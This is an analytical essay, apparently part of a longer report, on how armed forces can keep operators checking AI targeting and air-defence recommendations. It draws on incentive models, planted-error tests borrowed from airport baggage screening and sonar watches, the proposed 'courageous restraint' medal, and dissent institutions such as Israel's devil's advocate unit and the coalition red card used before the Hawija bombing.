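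His evidence that the worse AI led to better decisions is weak. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance, and the gap was only borderline significant even when he also scored how confident recruiters were in each decision. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have done much better by following every recommendation. Going by the published averages, they followed about 7 wrong recommendations and rejected about 18 right ones per 100 applications. Those with the almost perfect AI rejected 15% of its advice and were nearly always wrong to do so. A bonus for accuracy therefore did not prevent inattention or unjustified overrides.

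### Rewards for people on a salary

Holstein and colleagues expect bonuses to be harder to use where employees have fixed salaries, decisions must be immediate, or outcomes take a long time to emerge. Air defence crews have fixed salaries and must decide immediately, while strike planners often have fixed salaries and wait a long time to see outcomes. The experiment's participants looked at harmless photographs for small payments, so it did not test the motives an officer gets from career, comrades and a sense of duty. None of these studies used soldiers or offered anything like a promotion, so they give no estimate of how much a commendation would change a crew's behaviour.

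An armed force can still adapt the principle. To see how large a reward would have to be, suppose again that the duty officer personally loses 6 for wrongly rejecting good advice and 2 for following bad advice. If a correct override brings a credit of v, overriding is in the officer's interest when the chance of machine error is above

6/(6 + 2 + v).

To bring this down to the mission's threshold of 10%, the credit would have to be 52, more than eight times the penalty for a mistaken override. If only half of all correct overrides are discovered, the credit would have to be 104. But a credit of 7 would be enough if the force cut the penalty for a mistaken override from 6 to 1, so a medal will do little in a unit that still punishes honest mistakes.

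Annual appraisals are the easiest place to start because every officer already receives one. Reviewers from outside the unit could sample an officer's decisions during the year, and a superior could use that sample to record how the officer checked doubtful recommendations.

A commander can award a commendation soon after a correct override and explain publicly what the operator did, so that other crews learn what a good override looks like. The citation should name the evidence that the operator found. The Navy's commendation after the Vincennes disaster, by contrast, praised fast and precise firing.

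Promotion is the largest reward for correct overrides, but it requires the most reliable records. It works like a tournament because officers must outperform one another to win it. Greiner and colleagues found that tournament pay had much the same effect as pay for individual performance, but their participants all did the same kind of task, whereas officers encounter different numbers of machine errors. Suppose each officer handles 200 recommendations a year, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. An officer who catches half of the errors has a 37% chance of finishing the year without a correct override, while one who catches a quarter has a 39% chance of making at least one. A promotion board that counted correct overrides would often choose the officer who was worse at catching errors.

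In strike planning, nobody may ever learn whether an override was correct. A scheme that rewarded only overrides proven correct would mostly benefit operators in posts where decisions can be checked quickly.

### The medal for courageous restraint

In 2010, NATO commanders in Afghanistan considered rewarding soldiers for holding fire. General Stanley McChrystal, who led the NATO force, believed the war depended on winning civilian support, but civilian deaths were rising. In mid-April, Major General Nick Carter, the British officer commanding NATO troops in the south, proposed an award for "courageous restraint", according to an account on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog. It would have gone to soldiers who avoided deadly force, at some risk to themselves, to protect civilians.

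The proposal addressed a gap in what armed forces reward. Most of the highest American decorations reward valour in combat, as Snopes (2010) explains, and a medal for deliberately avoiding a combat action would have been unique. Duck of Minerva's *"Courageous Restraint" Medal* (2010) quotes McChrystal's spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Edward Sholtis, who argued that restraint could take as much discipline and courage as the acts that already earned medals. He also said that no decision had been made.

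Some soldiers and outside experts feared that the medal would embolden enemy fighters and confuse friendly forces, according to a Washington Examiner article that Richard (2010) reposted on a soldiers' forum as *Medals for "courageous restraint"*. Hot Air's *Military may soon start awarding medals for ... "courageous restraint"* (2010) quotes other passages from the article, in which one critic warned that people who second-guess themselves can put lives at risk. A soldier complained that the army was becoming a police force, and said that all troops could be honoured if commanders kept them on base.

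Other critics objected to what the medal implied. A legal adviser to US special forces called it a concession to people who claimed that American troops did not already follow the laws of war. The Washington Times (2010) wrote in an editorial that the medal suggested troops had a "natural urge to slaughter civilians" and deserved awards for overcoming it. The newspaper also pointed out that medals for saving lives were nothing new.

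McChrystal rejected a separate medal for restraint on 13 May 2010. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD News Briefing with Gen. McChrystal from the Pentagon* (2010), he described a photograph of a Marine shielding an Afghan man and child with his body. McChrystal said the Marine had killed nobody but had shown as much courage as anyone he had seen on the battlefield. He concluded that different kinds of courage did not need different medals. National Review reported that he still wanted restraint to be recognised.

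The command never created or awarded the medal, but by July a chain email claimed that it existed, that President Obama's team had designed it, and that most recipients had probably died. Snopes found that the idea came from NATO commanders, who had considered it only briefly.

Nobody received the medal, so its history doesn't show whether such an award would have saved civilians or endangered troops. But a special award can quickly become a symbol in a wider argument, as this one did in the dispute over rules that limited when troops could fire. Recognising good overrides through existing commendations, as McChrystal preferred for restraint, would attract less attention.

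The soldiers' objections also reveal a flaw that an override award could share. The medal would have favoured holding fire even when firing was the right decision. The award should cover an officer who correctly engages a missile that the software has labelled a friendly jet, as well as one who spares a jet that it has labelled a missile. As the remark about troops on base implies, holding fire is an achievement only if the soldier faced a difficult choice. The award should therefore require evidence of what the officer knew and had to decide.

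### Any override, a correct override or a documented check

A force could reward every override, only correct ones, or the work of checking. The table applies three scoring rules to operators who each receive 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. Operators A and B are the earlier pair with the same override rate but very different catch rates. In the last column, operators gain 9 points for each correct override and lose 1 for each mistaken one. This assumes that following bad advice does nine times as much harm as rejecting good advice.

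| Operator | One point per override | One point per correct override | Nine for a correct override, minus one for a mistaken one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (40 correct, 20 mistaken) | 60 | 40 | 340 |
| B (5 correct, 55 mistaken) | 60 | 5 | −10 |
| Overrides everything | 1,000 | 50 | −500 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding every override is the worst choice. It rewards A and B equally and gives the most to someone who ignores the machine completely. Its only advantage is that nobody has to find out what the right answer was. A unit could adopt it by accident, for example by setting a minimum override rate to prove that people are in control.

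Rewarding only correct overrides distinguishes A from B, but still favours the operator who rejects everything. That operator catches all 50 errors and loses no points for rejecting 950 correct recommendations. The deduction in the last column fixes this. Each score then equals the harm the operator prevented compared with accepting every recommendation, where one unit is the harm done by rejecting one correct recommendation. An operator who wants a high score will override whenever the chance of error is above 10%, which is the mission's threshold.

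Even this rule needs known outcomes and enough errors to count, so it works better in a simulator than on duty. It also requires commanders to resist increasing the deduction. If a mistaken override lost operators 9 points instead of 1, they would override only when they thought the machine was more likely wrong than right.

Officers can be rewarded for a documented check even when nobody knows whether their decision was right. An officer earns the reward by consulting a separate source, correctly reporting what it showed and explaining the decision, whether or not the officer then agreed with the machine. The software makes no mistakes on most nights, and officers can still earn the reward on those nights.

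As with process accountability, operators may follow the required steps without thinking for themselves, like the participants who pressed the button to solve an image and then copied the AI's answer. Having operators record a first judgment before the recommendation appears would make this harder.

Checking also takes time: 200 recommendations at 30 seconds each take an hour and 40 minutes. A force could limit the reward to tracks where the software reports low confidence or separate sources disagree. But jamming or a decoy can cause the software to report high confidence in a wrong recommendation, so reviewers should also reward checks on a random sample of high-confidence tracks, without telling operators in advance which ones.

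A sensible scheme would base routine appraisals on documented checks and reserve commendations for individual overrides that took skill or courage. Some of these commendations should go to overrides that turned out to be wrong, because many sound overrides will be wrong when the threshold for overriding is low. That would give crews a reason to believe that an honest mistake will not count against them.

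## Planting false recommendations to keep operators checking

Rewards for catching a machine's mistakes and penalties for missing them motivate operators less as the mistakes become rarer. A unit can counter this by planting false recommendations for operators to catch.

### Why pay for accuracy stops working

Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they find that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. An employer may then sensibly delay adopting the AI, let it run unsupervised and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a similar effect in investment, where better AI makes a project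 more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) extend Bastani and Cachon's result. In their model, the machine is wrong with probability p, and a worker chooses how much effort to put into checking it. The employer can see whether the final answer is right, but not how much effort the worker made.

Suppose a worker who puts in effort e catches a share e of the machine's errors, at a personal cost of e²/2. The employer pays R for each correct answer. The worker can then expect, per task,

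R × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2.

As effort e increases, the worker's expected pay rises at the rate pR and the cost of effort rises at the rate e, so the worker stops adding effort when e = pR. To get a worker to catch half of the errors, the employer must therefore pay R = 0.5/p for each correct answer.

| Machine error rate | Pay per correct answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 |
| 1% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 500 |

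The effort itself costs the worker only 0.125 per task. Nearly all the money rewards answers that the machine would have got right anyway.

Yin and colleagues prove that under any linear scheme, which adds a fixed amount for each correct answer, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. Spot checks of ordinary work do not help, because an employer who checks a tenth of the answers has to pay ten times as much for each correct answer checked. For all other schemes that depend only on accuracy, they prove the weaker result that pay must still grow without limit as p falls, but possibly only as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. Under this weaker bound, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the minimum pay by as much as cutting it from 10% to 1%.

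An employer who knows the error rate can get around the weaker bound by choosing a pay rule to suit that rate, because the bound's proof requires a single rule that keeps the worker trying at every error rate. At 1%, paying about 82 for each batch of 100 tasks completed without a mistake would also lead the worker to catch half of the errors, at an expected cost of about 0.50 per task. But at 0.1%, the batch would have to contain about 1,000 tasks, and someone would have to find out the right answer to every one. The model also rules out fines. A fine of 500 for each missed error would work in theory at 0.1%, but which operators paid it would depend largely on luck.

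Another option is to have people check only the cases where the AI is uncertain. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in their study did this and automated the confident cases. Like Holstein and colleagues' targeted bonus, this policy fails if a decoy makes the AI confident and wrong.

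### A bonus for errors with a known answer

Yin and colleagues propose turning a random share of tasks into tests, called sentinel tasks. With probability ρ, the software shows a planted wrong answer, and a worker who corrects it earns a bonus b. The worker's expected gain from effort e is then ρ × b × e − e²/2, which no longer depends on the machine's own error rate and is highest when e = ρ × b.

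If 5% of tasks contain planted errors, a bonus of 10 is enough to make the worker catch half of the planted errors and half of the machine's real ones. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10, or 0.25 per task, whether the machine is wrong 1% of the time or 0.1%. Planting half as many errors would require a bonus of 20, at the same expected cost.

The result assumes that workers respond rationally, know the planting rate and the bonus, and cannot tell a planted error from an ordinary task before checking it. If they can partly tell, their effort on an ordinary task depends on how likely they think it is to be a test. If that estimate falls from 5% to 4%, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they can recognise every planted error, they have no reason to check anything else, and the employer pays bonuses for perfect scores while real errors go through. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated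 workers, not on people.

Their model also leaves out false rejections. That suits data labelling, where a worker who rejects a wrong label must also supply the right one to earn anything. An officer, however, can correctly veto a wrong "engage" recommendation without knowing why it is wrong. By vetoing everything, the officer would earn 0.5 per recommendation for no effort, while a careful officer would net only 0.125 after subtracting the effort of checking. Deducting 0.5 for each correct recommendation rejected would cut the gain from vetoing everything to about 0.03. Where nobody learns which ordinary recommendations were correct, the unit would have to plant correct ones as well to apply this deduction.

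### Better checking or mere suspicion

Planted errors increase the share of wrong advice an officer sees. If the software is wrong 1% of the time and the unit plants errors in 5% of cases, nearly 6% of the advice is wrong. If following wrong advice is nine times as harmful as rejecting correct advice, the best threshold for an override without planted errors is a likelihood ratio of 11, meaning the evidence is 11 times as likely if the advice is wrong as if it is right. An officer who adjusted fully to the higher error rate would override at a ratio of 1.8.

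The table shows the consequences over 1,000 real recommendations, 10 of them wrong. The officer starts with a d′ of 1.5, and better checking raises it to 2.5.

| Effect of planting on the officer | Errors caught, out of 10 | Right advice rejected, out of 990 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planting | 2.0 | 9 | 82R |
| More suspicious | 6.5 | 129 | 161R |
| More suspicious and better at checking | 8.5 | 69 | 83R |
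| Better at checking | 6.1 | 13 | 48R |

Accepting every recommendation would mean a loss of 90R, so planting false ones does more harm than having no check at all if it only makes crews more suspicious. A unit can reduce this risk by telling crews how often the software's real recommendations are wrong, or by treating an override as a request for a second look instead of a final rejection.

### Why people miss rare targets

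People miss more targets when targets are rare, an effect psychologists studied well before AI advisers became common. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a 2019 review, reports that when targets are rare, people become more reluctant to report one, answer "nothing there" sooner, and look at fewer objects before giving up.

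*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the rare-target effect. It also cites researchers who reduced misses by letting people correct their last answer, giving different searchers different targets, or having two people read the same mammogram. Although a second reader helped with mammograms, working in pairs did not help the students studied by Skitka and colleagues, perhaps because the student co-pilots also had arithmetic to do.

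In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for a rare letter T among Ls. The researchers planted trials with known targets and told people afterwards how they had done, which reduced misses. But when people looked for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Eye tracking showed that the planted trials drew people's attention to the features of the frequently planted letter. People did not inspect more items or change their standard for reporting a target.

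This is a problem for the economic model, in which a worker who tries harder catches more errors of every kind. A battery that planted only jets mislabelled as missiles might teach its officers to catch only that error. Planted errors, like the failures shown in training, therefore have to include every type the unit cares about.

### Planted bombs in airport luggage

Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Fobes and McAnulty (1995), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)*, drew up a plan for the US Federal Aviation Administration to test it on baggage screeners. Airports around the world now use the method, under the name threat image projection.

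The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the pictures of some real passengers' bags, usually 1 to 4% of them. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether it planted the item. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the false image. If not, colleagues search the bag. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports also use the scores to reward or penalise screeners.

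In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. They compared screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of those items. Those who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

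The scores therefore measure something real, but the study does not show that planting improves detection, because it had no comparison group working without planted images. The average score rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners became more skilled or perhaps because they learned to recognize the stored images. The system also kept no usable record of false alarms, so the researchers could not tell whether screeners were better at detection or were just flagging more images.

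Planting solves the problem of having too few errors to count. In the early years, about 100 planted images per screener were enough for a rough comparison, and the average screener saw 345 in six months. As scores approached the maximum, differences between screeners shrank, and the same comparison required 189 images. When a score has consequences for the individual, Buser and colleagues recommend a stricter standard, which required 159 to 324 images.

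Some planted images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it.

The flaws seem to affect the scores only slightly. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 other screeners search the same images and estimated that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% without badly aligned items. Easy bags distorted the scores more. Leaving out the simplest ones lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points, and a real attacker would probably choose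 a cluttered bag.

Such a programme can lapse, as one did at US airports. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the Transportation Security Administration had stopped planting for long periods on new X-ray machines because of software problems. In 2013 nearly 14% of airports sent in no results, and headquarters did not study national trends in the results it had. The agency has since acted on the recommendation to collect complete data, according to GAO (2016).

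Screeners at 40 airports did worse on covert tests run by an outside contractor than they had on tests run by local staff. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret.

Baggage screening resembles only part of a military operator's work. The machines in Buser and colleagues' study had no automated explosive detection, so screeners looked for threats themselves instead of judging a recommendation. Their scores are evidence about omission errors. A screener's false alarm also delays a passenger by a few minutes, whereas an officer who rejects a correct missile warning may lose the airfield.

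### Signals in a sonar watch

The closest military precedent comes from sonar, where operators listen and watch for faint, rare signals. Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994), in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding*, inserted artificial signals into simulated watches and gave operators feedback on their performance. In four experiments, operators detected targets markedly sooner, and the benefit generally grew during the watch. A fifth experiment confirmed the result with trained sonar operators and prototype displays of an advanced system.

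Operators became more willing to report a target, but they also got better at telling targets from noise and spent more time looking at the display. False alarms rose modestly, and operators quickly recognised most of them as false. This is the best evidence that planting can improve checking as well as raise suspicion. The treatment combined planted signals with feedback, so the effect of each alone is unknown. Again, a sonar operator searching for a submarine is not judging a machine's advice.

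### Keeping a planted target away from a weapon

An airport can safely test screeners with a fake bomb, even if nobody notices it, because the bomb exists only on the screen. But an officer who misses a planted error in a live weapons queue approves a real attack. Even a false track in an empty sky is dangerous, as the Patriot crews' shooting down of the F/A-18 showed. Changing the label on a real track would be worse, since a missile relabelled as friendly could get through.

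| Where the unit plants errors | Main danger | Main weakness as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Live queue | A missed error leads to a real attack | None, because operators cannot tell it from duty |
| Simulator | Very little, if no weapon is connected | Operators know that nothing is at stake |
| Replayed past cases | A case leaks into current target files | Operators may remember the case, and real mistakes are scarce |
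| Parallel queue with a hard stop | The stop fails | Works only where the pace allows a delay |

In a parallel queue, operators see real and planted recommendations on the same screen, but their approvals go to a holding area first. A hard stop then removes every planted case before the rest reach a weapon. The stop should release only recommendations that match a list of real ones, so that a planted case with a missing tag stays blocked. However, a fault in the list could also block a real engagement.

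The stop that keeps approved false targets from reaching a weapon has to be extremely reliable. If a unit plants ten errors a night and operators approve half of them, they approve 1,825 false targets a year. If the stop fails once in 10,000 times, there is a 17% chance each year that at least one false target reaches a weapon. A second, independent stop with the same failure rate would reduce this to about 1 in 55,000, but two stops that run on the same software may fail together after one bad update.

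Planting errors is also more practical in posts that handle many recommendations. An analyst who reviews 100 proposed strikes a day could see five planted errors daily, or 100 in 20 working days. The duty officer at the airfield may see only two genuine "engage" recommendations a month. Ten planted ones a night would outnumber them by about 150 to one, and the officer could reasonably take the next real missile for a test. Keeping planted errors to 5% of "engage" recommendations would mean planting one roughly every nine or ten months, which is too few to motivate the officer or measure performance.

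Planted errors therefore suit strike planning better than air defence. Analysts could review replayed cases in a parallel queue hours before any aircraft takes off, and both people and software could then confirm that no false target remains on the list. Air-defence crews should see planted errors only in a simulator, never in a live queue, ideally at their own consoles during quiet hours with the launchers disconnected.

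A false target from a replayed case could stay in a database and be mistaken for real intelligence months later. The chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship resurfaced this way within the same operation. Each planted case therefore needs a permanent mark that operators cannot see but every later system can read.

### Recognition, time and trust

Yin and colleagues describe two ways to make planted errors hard to recognise. A unit can alter the software's output to create as many errors as it wants, but these may look unlike the machine's natural mistakes. The unit can instead reuse real mistakes that people have already corrected, though a good system makes few of them. Mixing the two makes recognition harder. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the images that screeners nearly always catch, and a military unit should likewise retire any planted error that most of its operators find.

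Operators may also learn when a unit plants errors. If the unit sensibly stops planting them during heavy fighting to save time, crews will soon know that no recommendation made during a raid is a test. They then lose the reward for checking when jamming and decoys make real errors most likely. The unit can reward checking under that pressure only in simulated raids.

Planted errors take up little time in quiet periods. At 55 seconds per check, ten a night would take about nine minutes. But the Canadian defence research report *Use of Vibrotactile Stimulation for Sustaining Attention of UAV Operators* (DRDC, 2014) warned that performance feedback and other established remedies may not be practical for drone crews on real operations.

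Telling operators whether a case was a test can mislead them. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no planted image. Similarly, an analyst who objects to a strike and learns that it wasn't a test might conclude that the software was right. The feedback should state only that the case is real and needs a second look. The opposite mistake is as serious. An analyst who finds a school on the target list may take it for a planted error, reject it and tell nobody that the database is wrong. Analysts should therefore report the reason for every rejection before they learn whether the case was a test.

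Keeping the programme secret would damage crews' trust in their commanders as well as in the software. Crews should know that errors are planted, roughly how often, and what happens after a low score. More practice is a better response to a low score than a reprimand, at least until the operator has faced enough planted errors for the score to be reliable.

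## Giving someone the duty and the protection to object

An operator who catches an error, planted or real, still has to speak up. That may mean contradicting a senior officer, and a mistaken veto can harm the operator's career. Some institutions make objecting somebody's job, or protect whoever objects, so that objections don't depend on one person's courage.

| Design | Who may object | What happens next | What shields the objector |
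|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate unit | A small team of intelligence officers | Senior leaders read the objection and may ignore it | Disagreeing is the team's job |
| National red card | An officer of the country whose aircraft would strike | That country's forces stay out | The officer answers to a national government |
| Legal adviser | A military lawyer | The commander decides | Professional standing |
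| Reasonable challenge | Anyone involved in planning | Planners should consider the point | Official guidance |
| Protected report | Anyone who makes or sees a mistake | Analysts look for patterns and issue warnings | Confidentiality and limited immunity |
| Stop-work right | Any worker | Work halts while someone checks the hazard | A rule against retaliation |

Only the red card and the stop-work right halt anything by themselves. The other designs put an objection before someone who can overrule it.

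### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Before the October 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence was convinced that Egypt was not ready to attack, and explained away the troops massing on Israel's borders. After the surprise attack, military intelligence created a small unit to argue against its own assessments. The unit's name, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely".

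Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of research in Israeli military intelligence, described the unit's method in 2007. Its officers criticise analysts' papers and write papers arguing the opposite conclusion. They also examine sudden changes for the worse that nobody expects. Their memos go straight to the director of military intelligence and other senior decision-makers, so the analysts' superiors cannot block them.

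The unit used this access in September 2023. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a Channel 12 report, the unit's head gave four warnings in the three weeks before Hamas attacked on 7 October. Two were notes to decision-makers in the army and the government, dated 21 and 26 September. The other two were statements at intelligence meetings, one before the head of military intelligence. The officer disagreed with the prevailing view that Hamas wanted quiet and argued that it would soon start a confrontation, mainly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations.

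This account comes from a letter the officer wrote two months after the attack. As reported, the warnings gave no date and did not describe a mass ground assault. But leaders did not have to believe the warnings to act on them. Suppose being caught unprepared is 199 times as bad as keeping extra troops on the border for a month. Leaders should then reject the reassuring assessment if they see more than a 0.5% chance that the officer is right. A commander who thought the officer 95% likely to be wrong should still have sent the troops.

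People without such access also raised the alarm. A report from IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes a signals intelligence sergeant who warned senior officers by email that Hamas's attack plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel responded to the warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." The Cipher Brief blames a hierarchy that showed too little respect for women and junior staff. It also criticises staff for passing on single reports without context, and cites a former head of the devil's advocate unit, who said a strategic warning must draw on all sources.

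An earlier false alarm also contributed. Agents of Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, noticed that people had activated a number of SIM cards before the attack, but dismissed the sign because a similar number had come into use a year earlier, according to Michigan Public (2025). Shin Bet and the army have investigated themselves, but in March 2025 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was still refusing a state commission of inquiry. It therefore remains unclear whether leaders weighed and rejected the unit's warnings or barely noticed them.

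#### When dissent becomes a ritual

Leaders may stop listening to someone assigned to dissent because they expect disagreement whatever the evidence. If a unit argues against every assessment, its disagreement doesn't help leaders identify the wrong ones. Suppose instead that it objects to 60% of wrong assessments and 5% of right ones. If 5% of all assessments are wrong, those it objects to have a 39% chance of being wrong. A unit can still write contrary papers as an exercise, but it needs a separate, rarely used signal for objections its officers believe.

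Experiments partly support the worry. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that sincere dissent stimulated more original thinking than a person playing devil's advocate. But Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's unchallenged advice, so assigning someone to object may still be better than having no one do it.

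Leaders can also treat dissent as a formality by thanking the dissenter and moving on. Requiring leaders to answer each serious objection in writing, and to state what evidence would change their minds, would make that harder and leave a record for a later inquiry.

### The red card in coalition air wars

In air campaigns led by the United States, an American headquarters assigns targets to aircraft from several countries. Each country appoints a red card holder, an officer who can keep its forces out of a strike. *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Andersen, 2019) draws on interviews with Danish officers who did this work. The holder's team has to approve a target before the country's jets can attack it. According to a summary by Utrecht University, the team considers whether it is allowed to strike, wants to, and can with the weapons available.

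The holder is better protected than most objectors because an officer who refuses is acting on a national mandate, and the coalition's commander does not control the officer's career at home. But that protection helps little when the officer lacks information, as a bombing by Dutch F-16s showed.

#### The bombing of Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch jets hit an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. Explosives stored there blew up, and at least 70 civilians died.

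The official inquiry, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), traced how the target was approved. Coalition planners calculated the expected harm to civilians, with a limit of zero deaths. The estimate for a first plan with five 500-pound bombs was too high, so they switched to one such bomb and five lighter ones. The estimate fell to one death by day, a guard, and none at night. However, the standard American method does not count secondary explosions. Intelligence had detected home-made explosives at the site about six times, but the papers at the target meeting did not include quantities. The CIA had also pointed out the risk to the neighbouring residential area.

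*Airwars learns that another Coalition ally had refused to conduct deadly Hawijah strike* (Treffers, 2020) quotes a Dutch defence ministry investigation, which found that planners thought the damage might exceed the estimate but would stay within the industrial area. The red card holder judged this acceptable. Dutch officers also had the attack moved from 21:00 to just before midnight, when fewer people would be outside. The blast damaged more than 400 buildings.

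The Dutch team could not do much more with the information it had. It relied entirely on American intelligence and could hardly assess it independently, according to the Dutch government's response to the inquiry, *Kabinetsreactie rapport commissie Sorgdrager* (2025). An officer who receives a target list from AI software without the underlying evidence would be in the same position.

It was also unclear who was supposed to object. The defence minister told parliament in 2023 that the commander of the F-16 detachment had held the red card at the time, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2023). The officer responsible for flying the missions therefore also had to decide when to refuse them. Two other officers had authority to use the card in the coalition's meetings, but they and a liaison officer each later said that one of the others had attended the first meeting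 on Hawija. An earlier defence minister had told parliament that the pilot could have called off the attack, but the inquiry found that the pilot had no say, as DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports.

A senior officer from outside the Netherlands told Treffers, on condition of anonymity, that at least one other ally had refused the strike. If that is true, using the red card kept that country out of the attack but protected no one in Hawija, because the coalition found another country to carry it out. A coalition could reduce this danger by sending each refusal, with its reasons, to whoever receives the mission next.

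#### From a veto to an approval

The Netherlands changed the procedure for its second deployment, in 2018. Previously, a strike went ahead unless a red card holder objected. Now a National Approval Authority has to approve each strike, with advice from specialists such as a pilot, a lawyer and an intelligence officer. If there isn't time to examine 5 targets out of 100, those five strikes no longer go ahead, as they would have under the old rule.

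The Dutch government has promised to include such a team in relevant future missions and, where possible, to place it where the information comes together. It is extending an existing course for red card holders to the whole team. These changes are sensible, but the inquiry did not conclude that better staffing would have prevented the deaths in Hawija. The coalition has not published a count of refusals, which would show how often the card changes anything.

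### What a legal adviser can stop

Military lawyers review proposed targets, but the commander makes the final decision, according to U.S. Air Force doctrine. The geographer Craig Jones interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other personnel, mostly about American and Israeli targeting. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*, he describes commanders who ask lawyers "can we go ahead?", as if lawyers could grant permission. A lawyer's doubts can therefore carry more weight in practice than the formal role suggests.

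That influence depends on the commander. In one Afghan case, a legal adviser said plainly that a strike on a convoy should not proceed, because nobody had positively identified the target and children were present. The commander disregarded the advice, and the vehicles turned out to be carrying civilians. During the 1991 Gulf War, an air force planner had a lawyer removed from the targeting team after a personality clash. Many advisers told Jones that they had to get along with commanders to stay involved, which gives them a reason to save their objections for the worst cases.

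The protection has weakened in the United States. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. Hvylya, citing The Economist, reports that the safeguards on commanders' judgment have eroded. It quotes a former commander who said that "the ultimate lawyer is the commander" and that a lawyer explains the consequences of a strike but does not forbid it.

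In June 2026 General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, distinguished between advice on "can we do this?" and advice on "should we do this?". Military leaders may give only the first kind, according to Just Security's *Can We Do This?* (2026). Caine was speaking about military leaders, not operators who check software. An analyst who reports that a target looks like a school is questioning the facts, which falls under "can we". But an analyst who thinks a lawful strike is unwise may conclude that such doubts are unwelcome at any level. A force that wants to hear these doubts has to name someone to receive them.

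### Reasonable challenge and advice from AI

Britain's Iraq Inquiry, led by Sir John Chilcot, criticised the flawed intelligence behind the 2003 invasion. The defence ministry responded in 2018 with a handbook for planners, *The Good Operation*. The handbook warns about groupthink, says that everyone can challenge a plan, and explains how to make a "reasonable challenge". It also recommends outside views, wargames and red teams (independent groups that look for weaknesses in a plan). In 2022 the ministry added an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which runs such exercises and has developed training in challenge with the foreign ministry.

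A junior planner can cite the handbook as an official text, which gives some protection against a charge of disloyalty. But because the handbook is only guidance, it does not let the planner delay an operation. The ministry has not published evidence that challenges have changed decisions.

An academic proposal would extend these methods to AI advice on whether to go to war. Its argument is that lessons about AI are not enough, because officials also need a duty to question recommendations and an institution that supports them when they do. It suggests:

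- red teams that test both the AI system and the officials' reasoning
- standing orders that let analysts demand an explanation before they accept a recommendation
- an audit trail that identifies who handled the analysis at each stage
- review by allies who have separate intelligence or less trust in the system

The proposal also covers where to put a red team, since leaders may overlook one that is too distant, and one that works too closely with them may adopt their assumptions. These are reasonable inferences from past intelligence failures, but nobody has tested the combination on officials using AI.

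Challenges have also made judgments worse. In 1976 outside experts known as Team B disputed the CIA's view of Soviet military power, and the CIA revised its estimates. Later assessments found that Team B had exaggerated much of the threat. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Pentagon office produced its own analysis of links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Senator Carl Levin called that analysis manipulated. A government therefore needs to record how often its challengers attack sound assessments, just as a commander needs to know how often an operator wrongly rejects a machine's correct advice.

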